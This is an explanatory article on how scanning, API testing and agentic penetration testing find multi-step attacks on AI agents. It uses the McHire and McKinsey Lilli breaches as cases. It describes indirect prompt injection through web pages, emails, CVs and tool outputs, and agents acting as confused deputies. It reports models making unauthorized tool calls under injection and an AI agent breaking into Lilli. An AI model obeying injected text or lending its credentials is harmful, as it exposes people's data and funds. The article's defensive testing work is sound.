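# How application scanning, API testing and agentic penetration testing find multi-step attacks on AI agents

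## What is tested and how the three methods work

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a software loop and can call tools, so it can act on other systems as well as produce text. For example, an agent that handles refunds reads the complaint, opens the order, decides whether the customer has a case and issues the payment. Companies connect such agents to mailboxes, customer databases, code repositories and payment systems, so an attacker who can steer an agent gains some of its access to those systems.

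Three of the methods for finding attacks on AI agents test the application while it runs. Application scanning uses an automated tool that logs in like a user. API testing directly tests the application programming interface (API), which other programs use to communicate with the application. In penetration testing, the tester acts like an attacker and tries to get as far as possible; AI agents now carry out some of these tests. Attacks made of several steps are hard for all three methods to find when each step passes the safeguard it meets.

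### The parts of an agent application

Much of an agent application is ordinary software. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a post on the Amazon Web Services security blog, lists APIs, databases and orchestration logic (the code that runs the agent's loop) alongside newer elements: models, prompt templates and retrieval pipelines, which fetch documents for the model to read.

People usually first encounter an agent through its *user interface*, which may be a chat window, a web page or an app with a login. An attacker can get in with their own account, with someone else's password, or without logging in if the developers left a page open. The interface can also leak private data. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes how this can happen when an application displays the agent's output without sanitizing it. The output can include an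 image URL that contains the data, which the browser sends to the attacker's server when it fetches the image.

The *API* sits behind the interface and takes requests from the web page and often from other programs. An attacker can send requests to it directly, which bypasses any restriction that exists only on the page. One well-known API weakness is broken object level authorization (BOLA), where the server does not check whether the caller is allowed to use the specific record requested.

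The application then builds a prompt by combining the developer's *instructions*, which set out the agent's purpose and limits, with the user's query, material from memory and any documents it has fetched. The *model* processes this prompt and plans what to do. An attacker can influence the plan by getting text into the prompt, without altering the model or the instructions, because, according to Díaz and colleagues, current language models do not rigorously separate the trusted parts of a prompt from the untrusted ones. Planning often runs in a loop in which the model takes a step, reads the result and plans again, so hostile text has another chance to enter in each round.

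*Memory* keeps facts and preferences from one session to the next. If the agent summarises a malicious document and stores a planted sentence as a fact, that sentence can influence later, unrelated work.

*Tools* are functions the agent can use, such as reading a record or sending an email, and an agent's request to use one is a tool call. A bad plan affects the world through these calls. Attacks can also enter through tools, because whatever a tool returns goes back into the prompt. Six cyber agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that a tool can send almost arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often than others.

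The agent needs *credentials* to use its tools, the keys and tokens that prove to other systems who is calling. An attacker who steals a key can act as the agent, and the agencies note that organisations make theft easier when they share one key among several agents or never change their keys. If the agent's credentials permit actions that the person talking to it is not allowed to take, that person can try, without stealing a key, to get the agent to take them. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. In a hypothetical case the agencies describe, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity, so the audit log looks normal.

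The last part is the *connected systems*, which include the mailbox, the customer database, the public web and sometimes other agents. Outsiders can write to many of these without logging in to the agent, for example by sending an email or filling in a support form. A tester who lists only the login page and the API as entry points misses the ones specific to agents.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

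Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, as when a customer persuades a shop's AI assistant to reveal its confidential instructions. In indirect injection, the text arrives in something the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They instead planted instructions in content that a model would retrieve, and showed that the attack worked against Bing's chat feature (then running on GPT-4), code-completion engines and test applications of their own. Text hidden from human visitors was enough to affect the Bing assistant when it read a web page. Those models are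 old now, but the delivery routes still work. An attacker can leave the text where a search will find it, send it by email, or trick a user into pasting it. The six agencies still named email and web search as routes in 2026.

Direct and indirect injection put different people at risk. In a direct injection the attacker works in his own session, with whatever rights he has there, while in an indirect injection he works through another person's session and uses that person's rights. *Generative AI Models* (2024), from the German security agency BSI, adds that an indirect injection may also keep the user's own request from being carried out as intended, and that attackers can hide the text in special characters that the model processes but the screen does not show. A human reviewer may therefore see nothing wrong with the document.

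Prompt injection works because a language model has no internal division between commands and data. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, wherever that text came from. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model treats the line as part of its instructions. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches the database as a command. Programmers can fix SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. He thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, so he advises them to limit what a manipulated model can do. AWS similarly says that access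 limits belong in ordinary software outside the model, since developers can instruct a model to respect a boundary but the model cannot reliably enforce it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that the same prompt can lead an agent to different actions on different occasions. Testers can therefore conclude little from one failed injection attempt.

### Control checks, attack paths and an invented example

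A control check tests one safeguard by itself, such as whether an endpoint (a single address in the API) rejects a caller who has not logged in, or whether the email tool blocks messages to an unknown recipient. An attack path, or chain, is a sequence of steps that ends in harm, in which each step makes the next one possible.

Suppose a furniture shop has an AI support agent. Customers write to it through a web form, which opens a ticket. The agent reads the ticket, looks up orders through an API and emails a reply. The shop has three safeguards, and its security team tests each one.

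| Safeguard | Control check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The web form strips program code from what customers write | Submit a ticket that contains code | The form strips the code: pass |
| The order API answers only callers with a support credential | Send requests with no login, then with a customer's login | The API refuses both: pass |
| The email tool writes only to the customer who opened the ticket | Ask the agent to write to some other address | The tool refuses: pass |

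An attacker opens a ticket in her own name and writes, in ordinary English, that the reply should include the delivery details of someone else's order. The form accepts the ticket because it contains no code. The model treats her sentence as part of its task, and the agent requests the order. The API receives a valid support credential and returns the record. The agent copies the name and home address into a reply, and the email tool sends it because the recipient is the customer who opened the ticket. All three safeguards worked as designed and would pass the same checks again.

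The shop has no rule that the record the agent reads in one step must belong to the person who receives the reply in a later step. None of the three checks compares the record's owner with the recipient. The order API receives an order number but no recipient, and the email tool receives a recipient but no information about where the text came from.

It is partly fair to call this a missing control, since one more check would have tested the rule if anybody had thought of it. Isolated checks miss such a path when the team bases them on existing safeguards, which is a natural way to draw up a list, and the flaw is a safeguard that nobody built. The practical question is which testing methods find a missing rule that no one has thought of beforehand.

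### The three methods

Dynamic application security testing (DAST) sends test inputs to a running application and evaluates its responses. The tester gives the tool a starting address and, for an authenticated scan, a login so that it can keep a valid session and reach what logged-in users can. According to IBM's *What is dynamic application security testing (DAST)?*, the tool maps the application's pages, links and functions, along with any API entry points listed in a definition document. It imitates common attacks, such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting (planting code that runs in another visitor's browser), and checks the responses for anomalies, error messages and unexpected behaviour. It records each suspicious response as a finding, along with its location. Every test needs a rule for deciding whether an attack worked, which testers call an oracle. A scanner's oracle is mostly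 a description of what suspicious responses look like.

API security testing sends requests directly to an application's machine interface. The tester starts with a list of the API's operations and at least two test identities, which are accounts or tokens that represent different users or roles. The requests are often well formed and would be legitimate from someone else. For example, customer A asks for customer B's invoice, or an ordinary user calls an administrator's function. A finding is a request that succeeds when it should be refused under the application's rules. The response may look normal, so the tester has to know who is allowed to do what to judge it. The distinction between this method and DAST is less clear in commercial products. Invicti, which published *Agentic AI security risks and governance for enterprise organizations* (2026), sells dynamic API testing that includes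 authenticated testing from several user perspectives.

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards institute NIST, defines penetration testing as mimicking real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. The tester receives a scope (the systems, accounts and actions that the owner allows the test to touch) and perhaps login details or source code, but no fixed list of inputs. NIST divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. A successful attack step may reveal a new system or grant new rights, so the tester returns to discovery to explore them. According to NIST, most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. A penetration test reports attacks that worked, whereas a scanner reports only that a weakness may exist. NIST also notes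 that penetration testing is labour-intensive, requires great expertise and may damage the target.

An agentic penetration test uses AI agents to do this work, partly to save labour. Invicti says its own product is up to ten times as fast as manual testing, with costs capped at $500 per assessment. These are the company's initial figures, and it adds that actual time, cost and coverage depend on the application.

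At the furniture shop, an ordinary scanner would submit its test strings to the web form and get an acknowledgement each time. If one of the strings steered the model, the scanner would miss it, because the evidence would arrive later in a mailbox and the scanner checks only the form's response. An API test with two customer accounts would end quickly, because the API rejects requests from all customers. A test with the agent's own credential would show only that support staff can read orders, as they should. A penetration tester trying to obtain a stranger's address would have a reason to write a ticket, read the reply and try again with different wording. She might still fail, or might not think of using the ticket form.

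### Penetration tests of agents and by agents

"AI agent penetration testing" can mean testing an AI agent or using AI agents to test something else. In the first sense, the agent is the target, and a person can run the test without using AI. For example, a consultant might write hostile support tickets and watch how a shop's assistant handles them. The second sense is usually called agentic penetration testing, and its target may be a company network or web shop that contains no language model. Both senses apply when an AI tester attacks an AI agent.

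In *AGENTSEC09-BP02 Conduct context-aware penetration testing with multi-agent attack simulation*, AWS recommends that customers test their agentic systems with AWS Security Agent, a product in which specialised AI agents do the testing. The product starts from the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of web application flaws, and adapts its plan to the documents and code it receives. AWS also tells customers to add agent-specific scenarios by hand, including prompt injection chains that cross from one agent to another, manipulated tool parameters, poisoned memory and ways around human approval. A customer who skips this step could easily commission a test that leaves out those attacks.

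Invicti similarly separates adversarial testing of the agent (prompt injection, tool misuse, insecure delegation) from security testing of the applications, APIs and logins around it. It recommends both, and says its own agentic product tests the surrounding applications and APIs. The furniture shop's leak starts with text aimed at the model and ends with an ordinary API returning a record, so a team that ran the two kinds of test separately could miss it in both.

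### Where the claim comes from

The claim that isolated checks miss multi-step attack paths comes, in its present form, from vendors. Invicti wrote on 31 August 2026 that prompt injection, excessive agent permissions and application flaws can combine into "multi-step attack paths that isolated control checks may miss". It supports its wider argument with survey figures on how many agents companies run and monitor, and with two supply-chain flaws, but neither flaw involved a series of safeguards that each passed its own check. AWS lists testing agent components in isolation among its "anti-patterns" and says generic scanners overlook flaws that appear only in orchestration, in tool parameters or in delegation between agents. It cites no incident or measurement for this, and the remedy it describes is its own service.

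The claim may still be true, and an older version of it comes from outside the market for agent testing. NIST wrote in 2008 that scanners mainly find what it called surface vulnerabilities, weaknesses that exist independently of any other. Several low-risk weaknesses may combine into a higher risk, and a tool that rates each of them as low can leave the assessor "falsely confident". NIST recommended penetration testing as the more reliable way to judge weaknesses in combination, but it was writing about networks and conventional applications and gave no data. The six agencies make a similar point about agentic systems, warning that compromised behaviour in one component can spread through the later steps, but they illustrate it with scenarios they devised themselves.

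Evidence that isolated checks miss multi-step attacks has to come from incidents and experiments, but not every successful attack on an agent counts. If attackers entered through an endpoint that required no login, a single control check would have found the hole, and the case is an argument for doing simple checks properly. A case supports the claim when the safeguards along the path worked as designed, or had flaws so minor that a team reviewing each one separately would have postponed fixing them. It also matters who found the path and how, because the more expensive methods that vendors offer instead may also miss a path that no isolated check would reveal.

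## API testing under two identities and the McHire chatbot

McHire is a recruitment website that 90% of McDonald's franchisees used in 2025. Applicants chat with a Paradox.ai bot called Olivia, which takes their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got from the login page to other people's records in a few hours, and reported their findings on 30 June 2025. They used two flaws, and a control check exists for each, so McHire is weak evidence that isolated checks miss multi-step attacks. It is more useful as a reminder to check whether a logged-in user can open somebody else's record, which teams often don't do.

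### From a test account to strangers' records

*Would you like an IDOR with that?* (Carroll and Curry, 2025) describes how the two researchers first applied for a job and tried prompt injection on the chatbot, Olivia. This failed, apparently because the bot chose from preset responses. They then tried the login page for restaurant owners, which directed owners to McDonald's own sign-on system but had a smaller link for Paradox staff. Through that link, they logged in using the same run of consecutive digits as both user name and password.

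They were now administrators of a test restaurant whose employees all worked for Paradox. This gave them no real applicants' data, and they note that they had not yet shown any harm. A team that reviewed the weak password by itself could easily have rated it minor and postponed fixing it.

The researchers applied to one of the test restaurant's vacancies and opened their own application to see the employer's side of the process. The page fetched the applicant's details from an internal API, using an applicant number a little over 64 million. When they lowered the number, the API returned a stranger's name, email address, phone number and home address, along with a token for logging in to the applicants' site as that person.

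The API flaw could be exploited without the bad password. Carroll and Curry write that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have used it, which would include staff at an ordinary franchise. If Paradox had only closed the test account, all of these people could still have accessed the records.

The researchers estimated that the flaw could have exposed more than 64 million applicants. Paradox replied in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the researchers had downloaded seven chat records, five of which contained personal details, and that nobody else had used the account. It also said that most of the chat records were not linked to a candidate and held no personal data. Both descriptions can be true, because the researchers described what an attacker could have reached and Paradox described what the researchers looked at. But the number of real people behind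 the 64 million records remains unknown.

Paradox also conceded that none of its penetration tests had found the API flaw. Nobody had logged in to the test account since 2019, and Krebs on Security (2025) reports that in February 2019 the company announced it had passed audits against the security standards ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. Paradox has not said what scope or test identities its penetration testers received, so any explanation of why they missed the flaw is a guess.

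### Why the request looks legitimate

The API flaw at McHire was a case of BOLA. The researchers' title uses the older name, IDOR (insecure direct object reference). Kaur (2026), in *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild*, uses IDOR for the technique of supplying a direct reference to someone else's object and BOLA for the missing server check that lets the technique work.

A BOLA request is well formed. A manager who opens her own applicant's record and an attacker who opens a stranger's both send a valid session and an existing record number. A web application firewall blocks requests that resemble known attacks, so it has nothing to match here. *AuthProbe* (Barach, 2026) describes a related problem for a scanner with one login: it can confirm that the endpoint returns data, but not whose data it is.

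Carroll and Curry also had only one login. They recognised the leak because the person on the screen was not the applicant they had invented, which is obvious to a human but not covered by a scanner's oracle. Their proof required looking at real strangers' details, whereas a tester with two accounts can prove the same flaw on records she made up herself.

Monitoring ordinary traffic cannot easily replace active testing. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to infer from past requests who may do what to which object. Lin, Cheng and Mao point out that a successful response does not prove that the request was permitted, because the application that sent it may contain the flaw the monitor is meant to detect. On 64,400 synthetic requests, their prototype caught every attack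 but also flagged about a third of the legitimate requests. An active test avoids much of this uncertainty because the tester deliberately sends forbidden requests under identities whose rights she already knows.

### AuthProbe step by step

Barach released AuthProbe, an open-source tool that runs such tests automatically, in July 2026. It needs the API's address, credentials for at least two test identities, and the API's OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of the API's operations. Suppose a tester sets up three restaurants on a hiring site, each with its own manager account and twenty invented applicants. AuthProbe would then work as follows.

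1. It searches the OpenAPI document for pairs of read operations, where one lists records of some kind and the other returns a single record by its identifier. Here it finds an operation that lists applicants and another that fetches one applicant.
2. It calls the list operation as each manager and notes the identifiers that come back. It treats these as the records that the manager owns.
3. It fetches every record as its owner.
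4. It fetches every record again as each of the other managers, who should not be able to see it.
5. It compares the identifier in each response from step 4 with the identifier it asked for.

Write *a* for the identity playing the attacker, *o* for a record that another identity owns and *a* does not, and *r* for the response when *a* asks for *o*. AuthProbe reports a leak when

Leak(*a*, *o*) = ok(*r*) and obj(*r*) and id(*r*) = id(*o*).

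In words, the response has a success status, and its body is a record with the requested identifier. A success status alone is not enough, because some APIs return a success status and a generic error message when a request is forbidden.

Barach describes this as a comparison with the owner's copy from step 3, but the published condition checks only identifiers and never uses that copy. AuthProbe would therefore report a leak if an API sent outsiders a harmless stub containing only the applicant's number. It would also miss a full record returned in a changed format that left the number out, as Barach acknowledges. Comparing the contents of the two responses would settle many of these cases, and AuthProbe has already made the necessary requests.

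With *n* identities that own *m* records each, AuthProbe makes *n* list requests, *nm* requests as owners and *n*(*n* − 1)*m* requests as attackers.

| Step | Calculation | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| List the applicants as each manager | 3 | 3 |
| Fetch each applicant as the owner | 3 × 20 | 60 |
| Fetch each applicant as the other two managers | 3 × 2 × 20 | 120 |
| Total | | 183 |

The total simplifies to *n* + *n*²*m*. Doubling the applicants to forty per restaurant gives 363 requests, while doubling the restaurants to six gives 726, so adding identities increases the total faster than adding records. These figures cover one kind of record and leave out AuthProbe's smaller probes. One requests data without any login. Another tries the numbers just above and below a record the identity owns, much as Carroll and Curry did. A third checks whether the API answers differently for a record that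 exists but is off limits and for one that does not exist, since an attacker could use the difference to learn which numbers are real.

The tester can apply one rule, that a restaurant should not read another's applicants, without writing a separate rule for each endpoint. Managers of two different restaurants each request the other's records, and every such request should fail. The method can therefore find a missing check on an endpoint that no one had thought about, provided that the endpoint appears in the API description and the broken rule is about ownership.

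### What AuthProbe does not test

Barach evaluated the tool on two small purpose-built APIs, one with a flaw like McHire's and one with that flaw repaired. Using two identities with three job applications each, AuthProbe reported all six cases in which one identity could read the other's application on the flawed API. It also reported a successful request for a neighbouring ID number and warned that the numbers were guessable. It reported nothing on the repaired API. The test shows that the algorithm works on the flaw it was designed to find, but it doesn't measure a detection rate for real APIs, which Barach leaves to future work.

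AuthProbe might not have been able to find the McHire flaw unaided. Its automatic search looks for pairs of GET requests, which read data. Barach's replica of McHire has such a pair, but the vulnerable endpoint in the real McHire took the applicant's number as a parameter of a PUT request, which normally updates data. An operator can describe other resources by hand, but only if they know those resources exist.

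A more basic weakness is that AuthProbe relies on the list operation to show who owns what. If the list itself leaks and shows each manager all sixty applicants, AuthProbe will treat every manager as the owner of every record. It will then have no forbidden requests to try and will report no cross-reads. Barach notes that such a discrepancy would be worth reporting, but the published algorithm does not check for it. Some applications do work this way. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes designs in which the server sends every record to the browser, and code on the page decides which ones the user may change or delete. The tester can avoid this problem by creating the records and keeping her own list of which identity made each one.

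Ownership can also be the wrong rule for deciding access. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) gives the example of a server that checks only ownership and so wrongly refuses a user who has been granted access to a colleague's note. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier source-code analysis tool, which assumed that only an article's owner may update it and so misjudged an ordinary reader who clicks "like". A good set of tests therefore includes requests for other people's records that should succeed.

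### Writes and harvested identifiers

AuthProbe tests only reads, and Kaur's study suggests how much that leaves out. Kaur, who works at the API security company APIsec, examined the 200 most upvoted public reports from January 2021 to January 2026 that carried one of two access-control labels on the bug bounty platform HackerOne. Of these, 84 were confirmed cases of BOLA, which Kaur sorted into six families by what had gone wrong.

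| Family | What the attacker does | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-level | Changes, deletes or triggers something on another user's object | 35 | 41.7% |
| Direct reference | Opens another user's object with a known or guessable identifier | 31 | 36.9% |
| Tenant isolation | Reaches the data of another organisation | 7 | 8.3% |
| Workflow context | Uses access that should have ended when the object's state changed | 5 | 6.0% |
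| Chained disclosure | Harvests an identifier in an earlier step, then uses it | 4 | 4.8% |
| Object rebinding | Alters the field that says who owns the object | 2 | 2.4% |

The largest family is unauthorized actions, which a read-only tool does not attempt. In one case, an attacker with an ordinary Mozilla session could delete someone else's account by putting the victim's email address in the request. The exact share is uncertain. HackerOne's own bug bounty program supplied many of these reports, and when Kaur weighted every program equally, the share fell to 32.4%. A language model did much of the sorting under human review, and its classifications matched Kaur's independent judgement on 17 of 20 sample reports. Even at 32.4%, unauthorized actions are too common for a team to treat tests of write operations as optional.

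Tests of write operations need a different way to judge the result, because a success response does not prove that anything changed. In a benchmark for agent tools, Liu keeps a ledger of the writes that actually took place and judges each attack by it. A tester without access to such a ledger can log in as the owner before and after the attempt and compare the record. Disposable records are safer for this, since a successful test may delete them.

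Only four of the 84 cases (4.8%) required the attacker to harvest an identifier in a separate step. In one, on a US Department of Defense system, a first query returned 2,000 identifiers of other users' files, and a second endpoint returned the files without checking who had requested them. Kaur also counts techniques separately from families, and in that count another endpoint leaked an identifier in six cases (7.1%). The true share may be higher, because bug hunters are less likely to find and report attacks that are harder to reproduce.

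A two-identity test can find these flaws without harvesting an identifier, even though the cases look like attack paths that an isolated check would miss. The tester controls the victim's account, so she can read the identifier there, request the file directly from the second endpoint, and see whether the endpoint returns it. Kaur also attributes the flaw to the missing ownership check at that endpoint and treats the leaked identifier as the condition that makes it exploitable. For this class of flaw, the HackerOne evidence gives little support to the claim that isolated checks fail. It suggests that teams need a better isolated check, one that uses two identities and covers both reads and writes on every endpoint that accepts an identifier.

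That check is still needed when identifiers are hard to guess. Among cases where the reports revealed the identifier format, 39.2% involved something other than a plain sequential number. Some of these were encoded identifiers that an attacker could decode, increase by one and encode again.

### Testing whether an agent lends its privileges

An agent complicates the comparison because it often has its own credentials, so it can become a confused deputy. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which has access, looks them up.

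A tester can extend the two-identity test to catch this. She picks a record that belongs to test user A and that test user B must not see. She then requests it directly from the API as B, through the agent while logged in as B, and directly from the API with the agent's service credential, which the system's owner has to supply for the test.

| Directly, as user B | Through the agent, as user B | Directly, with the agent's credential | What the result reveals |
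|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | Either | Either | The API has a BOLA flaw, and an attacker does not need the agent |
| Refused | Returned | Returned | The agent lends B its own privileges |
| Refused | Refused | Returned | The agent's credential reaches the record, and only the model or the code around it stands in the way |
| Refused | Returned | Refused | The record reached B by another route, such as memory, a cached copy or a second credential |
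| Refused | Refused | Refused | The API keeps this record from the agent as well as from B |

At the furniture shop, the order API would correctly refuse the customer's request and accept the agent's credential. A tester would have to compare those responses with the agent's email to see that the customer got something the API had denied her.

When the API denies access to both B and the agent's credential, the tester should also request a record that the agent is allowed to read. Otherwise, the tester could mistake an expired credential for a working access control. The test also assumes that the agent identifies B correctly, which is unsafe if the agent links people to accounts by email address, as ServiceNow's Virtual Agent did.

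The agent's answer is harder to judge than an API response because it is prose, and the model may paraphrase a record or invent one. The tester can put a unique made-up phrase in A's record and search for it in the reply, in outgoing emails and in the log of tool calls. The log can show that B's request made the agent read A's record even if the agent then declined to repeat it. In that case, a differently worded request might get the agent to reveal the data.

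The result that most needs a second look is when the agent refuses B even though its credential can reach the record. The tester has to find out whether a rule in the software stopped the request or the model just didn't make it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks whether the agent is allowed to use the values in a particular call, such as an account number. Developers can add such a check, and Mellafe Zuvic recommends one he designed and built himself.

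In his demonstration, he replaced the model's output with a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's default code executed it against a simulated payment service. A tester can use the same method by giving the agent's software a prepared call that requests A's record on B's behalf. If the software executes the call, the earlier refusal came from the model alone.

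Such a refusal may not last. In a related benchmark that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, 12 cheaper models under prompt injection attempted an unauthorized call in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore open a security hole without changing any access rules. The tester should repeat the request in different words, and again after every change of model.

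The order of the requests can also matter. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a separate MCP server holds the credentials and contacts the database or service. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* that the database then receives only the server's identity, not the caller's. They analysed 6,137 MCP servers, mainly through their code, and judged 46.4% insecure because authorization was missing or because the server reused it from one call for later ones. An agent on such a server might refuse B in a fresh session but serve B once A has logged in, so the tester should try both cases. The service's logs may not distinguish the two users, because when users share a token, all their actions appear under one identity (*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2025).

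The three requests compare B's permissions with the agent's, so they cannot detect an attack that stays within the user's own permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. If the user is allowed to make payments, the service would have accepted the same request from her directly, so the comparison finds no difference. To catch the attack, a tester has to plant a payment request in the inbox, ask the agent for a summary, and check whether the service pays.

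## Application scanning and the flaw in McKinsey's Lilli

A test with two identities checks which records each identity can use, on endpoints the tester already knows about. An authenticated scan is less tailored to how the application works but covers more of it, because it looks for known types of flaw on every page and endpoint it can find, including those nobody suspected. However, a scan that fails halfway can report no findings, just as a scan of a secure application would.

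In early 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells security testing by AI agents, announced that its agent had broken into Lilli, the AI platform the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff. The agent used a database flaw that, according to CodeWall, a popular scanner had missed.

### The steps of an authenticated scan

The scanner was ZAP, a free tool many people still call OWASP ZAP after the foundation that used to host it. An authenticated scan with ZAP or a similar tool has six steps.

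1. The scanner logs in with a test identity.
2. It checks during the scan that the session is still valid, and logs in again if it isn't.
3. It discovers pages and endpoints by following links, operating the site in a browser and reading any API definition.
4. It replaces parts of the requests it has collected with test inputs.
5. It applies an oracle to each response.
6. It repeats suspicious requests to confirm the finding, and a person then tries to reproduce it.

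The first step can fail without an error message. Many websites build their pages with JavaScript, so a scanner has to explore them in a real browser. ZAP's older login methods sent the credentials straight to the server. ZAP's *Authentication Improvements* (2025) advises against those methods, because the browser used to explore the site may still be logged out and will then see only public pages. The newer method logs in through that browser, as a user would. CAPTCHAs and one-time codes can still block it, and ZAP's *Diagnosing Auth Problems* recommends disabling them for the test.

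Sessions also end during a scan. ZAP recognises a valid session by a text pattern, such as a logout link on the page. ZAP's *Authentication Verification Strategies* explains that the tester can have ZAP check every message for the pattern, or fetch one chosen page at intervals and check only that page. With the second option, ZAP assumes between fetches that the session is still in the state it last found. Smith (2022), in *Authentication using Cookie based*, described a scan that lost its session and later regained it. The remedy was to check a page every 60 requests. Even with that setting, the server could end the session just after a check, and dozens of test inputs would then reach only the login page while ZAP counted them as logged in. Because those inputs would never reach the function under test, they would produce no finding.

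A wrong pattern does more damage, because it can hide the problem for the whole scan. Bandivadekar (2026), in *ZAP Authentication Issue for Form based Authentication*, reported that ZAP showed a successful login with the wrong credentials and a failed one with the right credentials. A reply advised checking the patterns. If the tester supplies no pattern, ZAP skips the check. Commercial scanners have the same difficulty. Intruder, which sells one, says in *How to know if the scanner authenticated properly* that it cannot conclusively verify whether a login worked, and offers customers a screenshot of the page after login instead.

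The scanner can log itself out during discovery if its crawler follows a "log out" link. ZAP has an option to avoid such links, but in July 2025 one of its three crawlers did not yet support it. Discovery also misses any endpoint that no page uses and no API definition lists. The final report contains no findings for such an endpoint, which a reader can easily mistake for a pass.

ZAP alters only the parts of a request that its settings select. ZAP's *Options Active Scan Input Vectors screen* warns that leaving some parts out may cause it to miss vulnerabilities. In *SQL Injection attacks not running*, Morph (2025) describes a scan in which the SQL injection tests did not run on fields nested inside another object until Morph changed the input settings.

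Scanners usually detect SQL injection by one of three signs, which are a database error in the response, a response that changes when the injected condition changes from true to false, or a delay that the test input causes in the database. They can't use the first sign if the application hides its errors, and they can miss all three if the effect appears later on another page. The team may also dismiss a real flaw as a false alarm if the session has expired by the time somebody repeats the request to confirm it, because the flaw will not reproduce.

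Testers can guard against much of this. According to ZAP's *Authentication Help* (2023), ZAP records statistics on its logins, and testers can set an automated run to fail when logins start to fail. They can also compare the endpoints that the scan reached while logged in with the developers' list. On a test copy of the application, they can plant a harmless flaw behind the login. If the scan misses it, a lack of other findings behind the login is little evidence that the rest of that area is secure.

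### How CodeWall's agent got in

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, a blog post of 9 March 2026, dates the Lilli break-in to 28 February. Lilli lets McKinsey's consultants chat with an AI model, analyse documents and search the firm's past research. CodeWall's agent began with a domain name and no login. It found that anyone could read Lilli's API documentation, which listed more than 200 endpoints, and that 22 of them worked without a login. One of the 22 saved users' search queries to the database.

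Requests to this endpoint used JSON, a text format in which every value has a field name. A search request might contain a field called "query" with the value "steel prices". McKinsey's developers had protected the values in the standard way, by passing them to the database separately from the command. But the program pasted the field names into the text of the command, so someone could alter the command by sending an altered field name.

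In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo cites OWASP's warning that the standard protection for values does not cover table and column names. A program that has to build commands from field names should accept only names on a fixed list.

The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated its field names word for word. It then sent fifteen variations, and each error message revealed a little more about the command's structure, until the responses contained live data. CodeWall says the agent combined this flaw with a case of BOLA to read individual employees' search histories.

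Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack that the attack took two hours and cost $20 in model usage. CodeWall advertises that no human was in the loop and that the agent suggested McKinsey as a target, but Price said he had prompted a model to look for high-profile organisations with public disclosure policies, which invite outsiders to report security flaws.

### Why ZAP may have missed the flaw

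CodeWall writes that standard tools would not flag this kind of injection and that ZAP did not find it. Price told The Stack that CodeWall ran ZAP against Lilli itself. Neither account gives ZAP's version or settings, or explains whether ZAP received the API documentation and reached the vulnerable endpoint.

ZAP's default settings may fully explain why it missed the flaw. In December 2025, Simon Bennetts of the ZAP project answered a user's question about JSON requests in the forum thread *How to Perform all XSS Attacks on POST Body*. He wrote that ZAP attacks the values in such a request but by default not the parameter names, because testing the names would typically double the scan time and is usually not effective. He added that a script supplied with ZAP turns these tests on. If CodeWall ran ZAP without the script, ZAP never tested the parameter names, which were the vulnerable part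 of the request. CodeWall could settle this by publishing its ZAP configuration.

Attacks on parameter names have been documented since at least 2008, when Stuttard, a developer of the commercial scanner Burp, wrote an article about them. In his mailing-list post *Parameter name injection*, Stuttard (2012) cited that article and said that Burp tested parameter names. Burp's maker, PortSwigger, still documents a test in which the scanner adds its own parameter and attacks that parameter's name. Tenable also has a setting for extensive tests of parameter names. It is unknown whether either product would have found the flaw in Lilli, but CodeWall's remark about standard tools is too broad.

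Price also said that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years. McKinsey has not commented on this publicly, and nobody has published what those tests covered.

The Lilli case is weak evidence that isolated checks miss multi-step attacks, and it supports complete coverage more than a new kind of test. The first weakness was a set of endpoints that required no login, which a single control check can find. The second was an injection flaw that was enough by itself to expose the database, and a scan that altered field names had a fair chance of finding it. The BOLA flaw added to the damage, but the attacker did not need it to get in.

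### Scanning with and without a login

The 22 open endpoints also show why one scan is not enough. An authenticated scanner sends its session with every request, so it gets a normal response whether or not the endpoint requires a login. The scan therefore doesn't show which endpoints are open to anyone.

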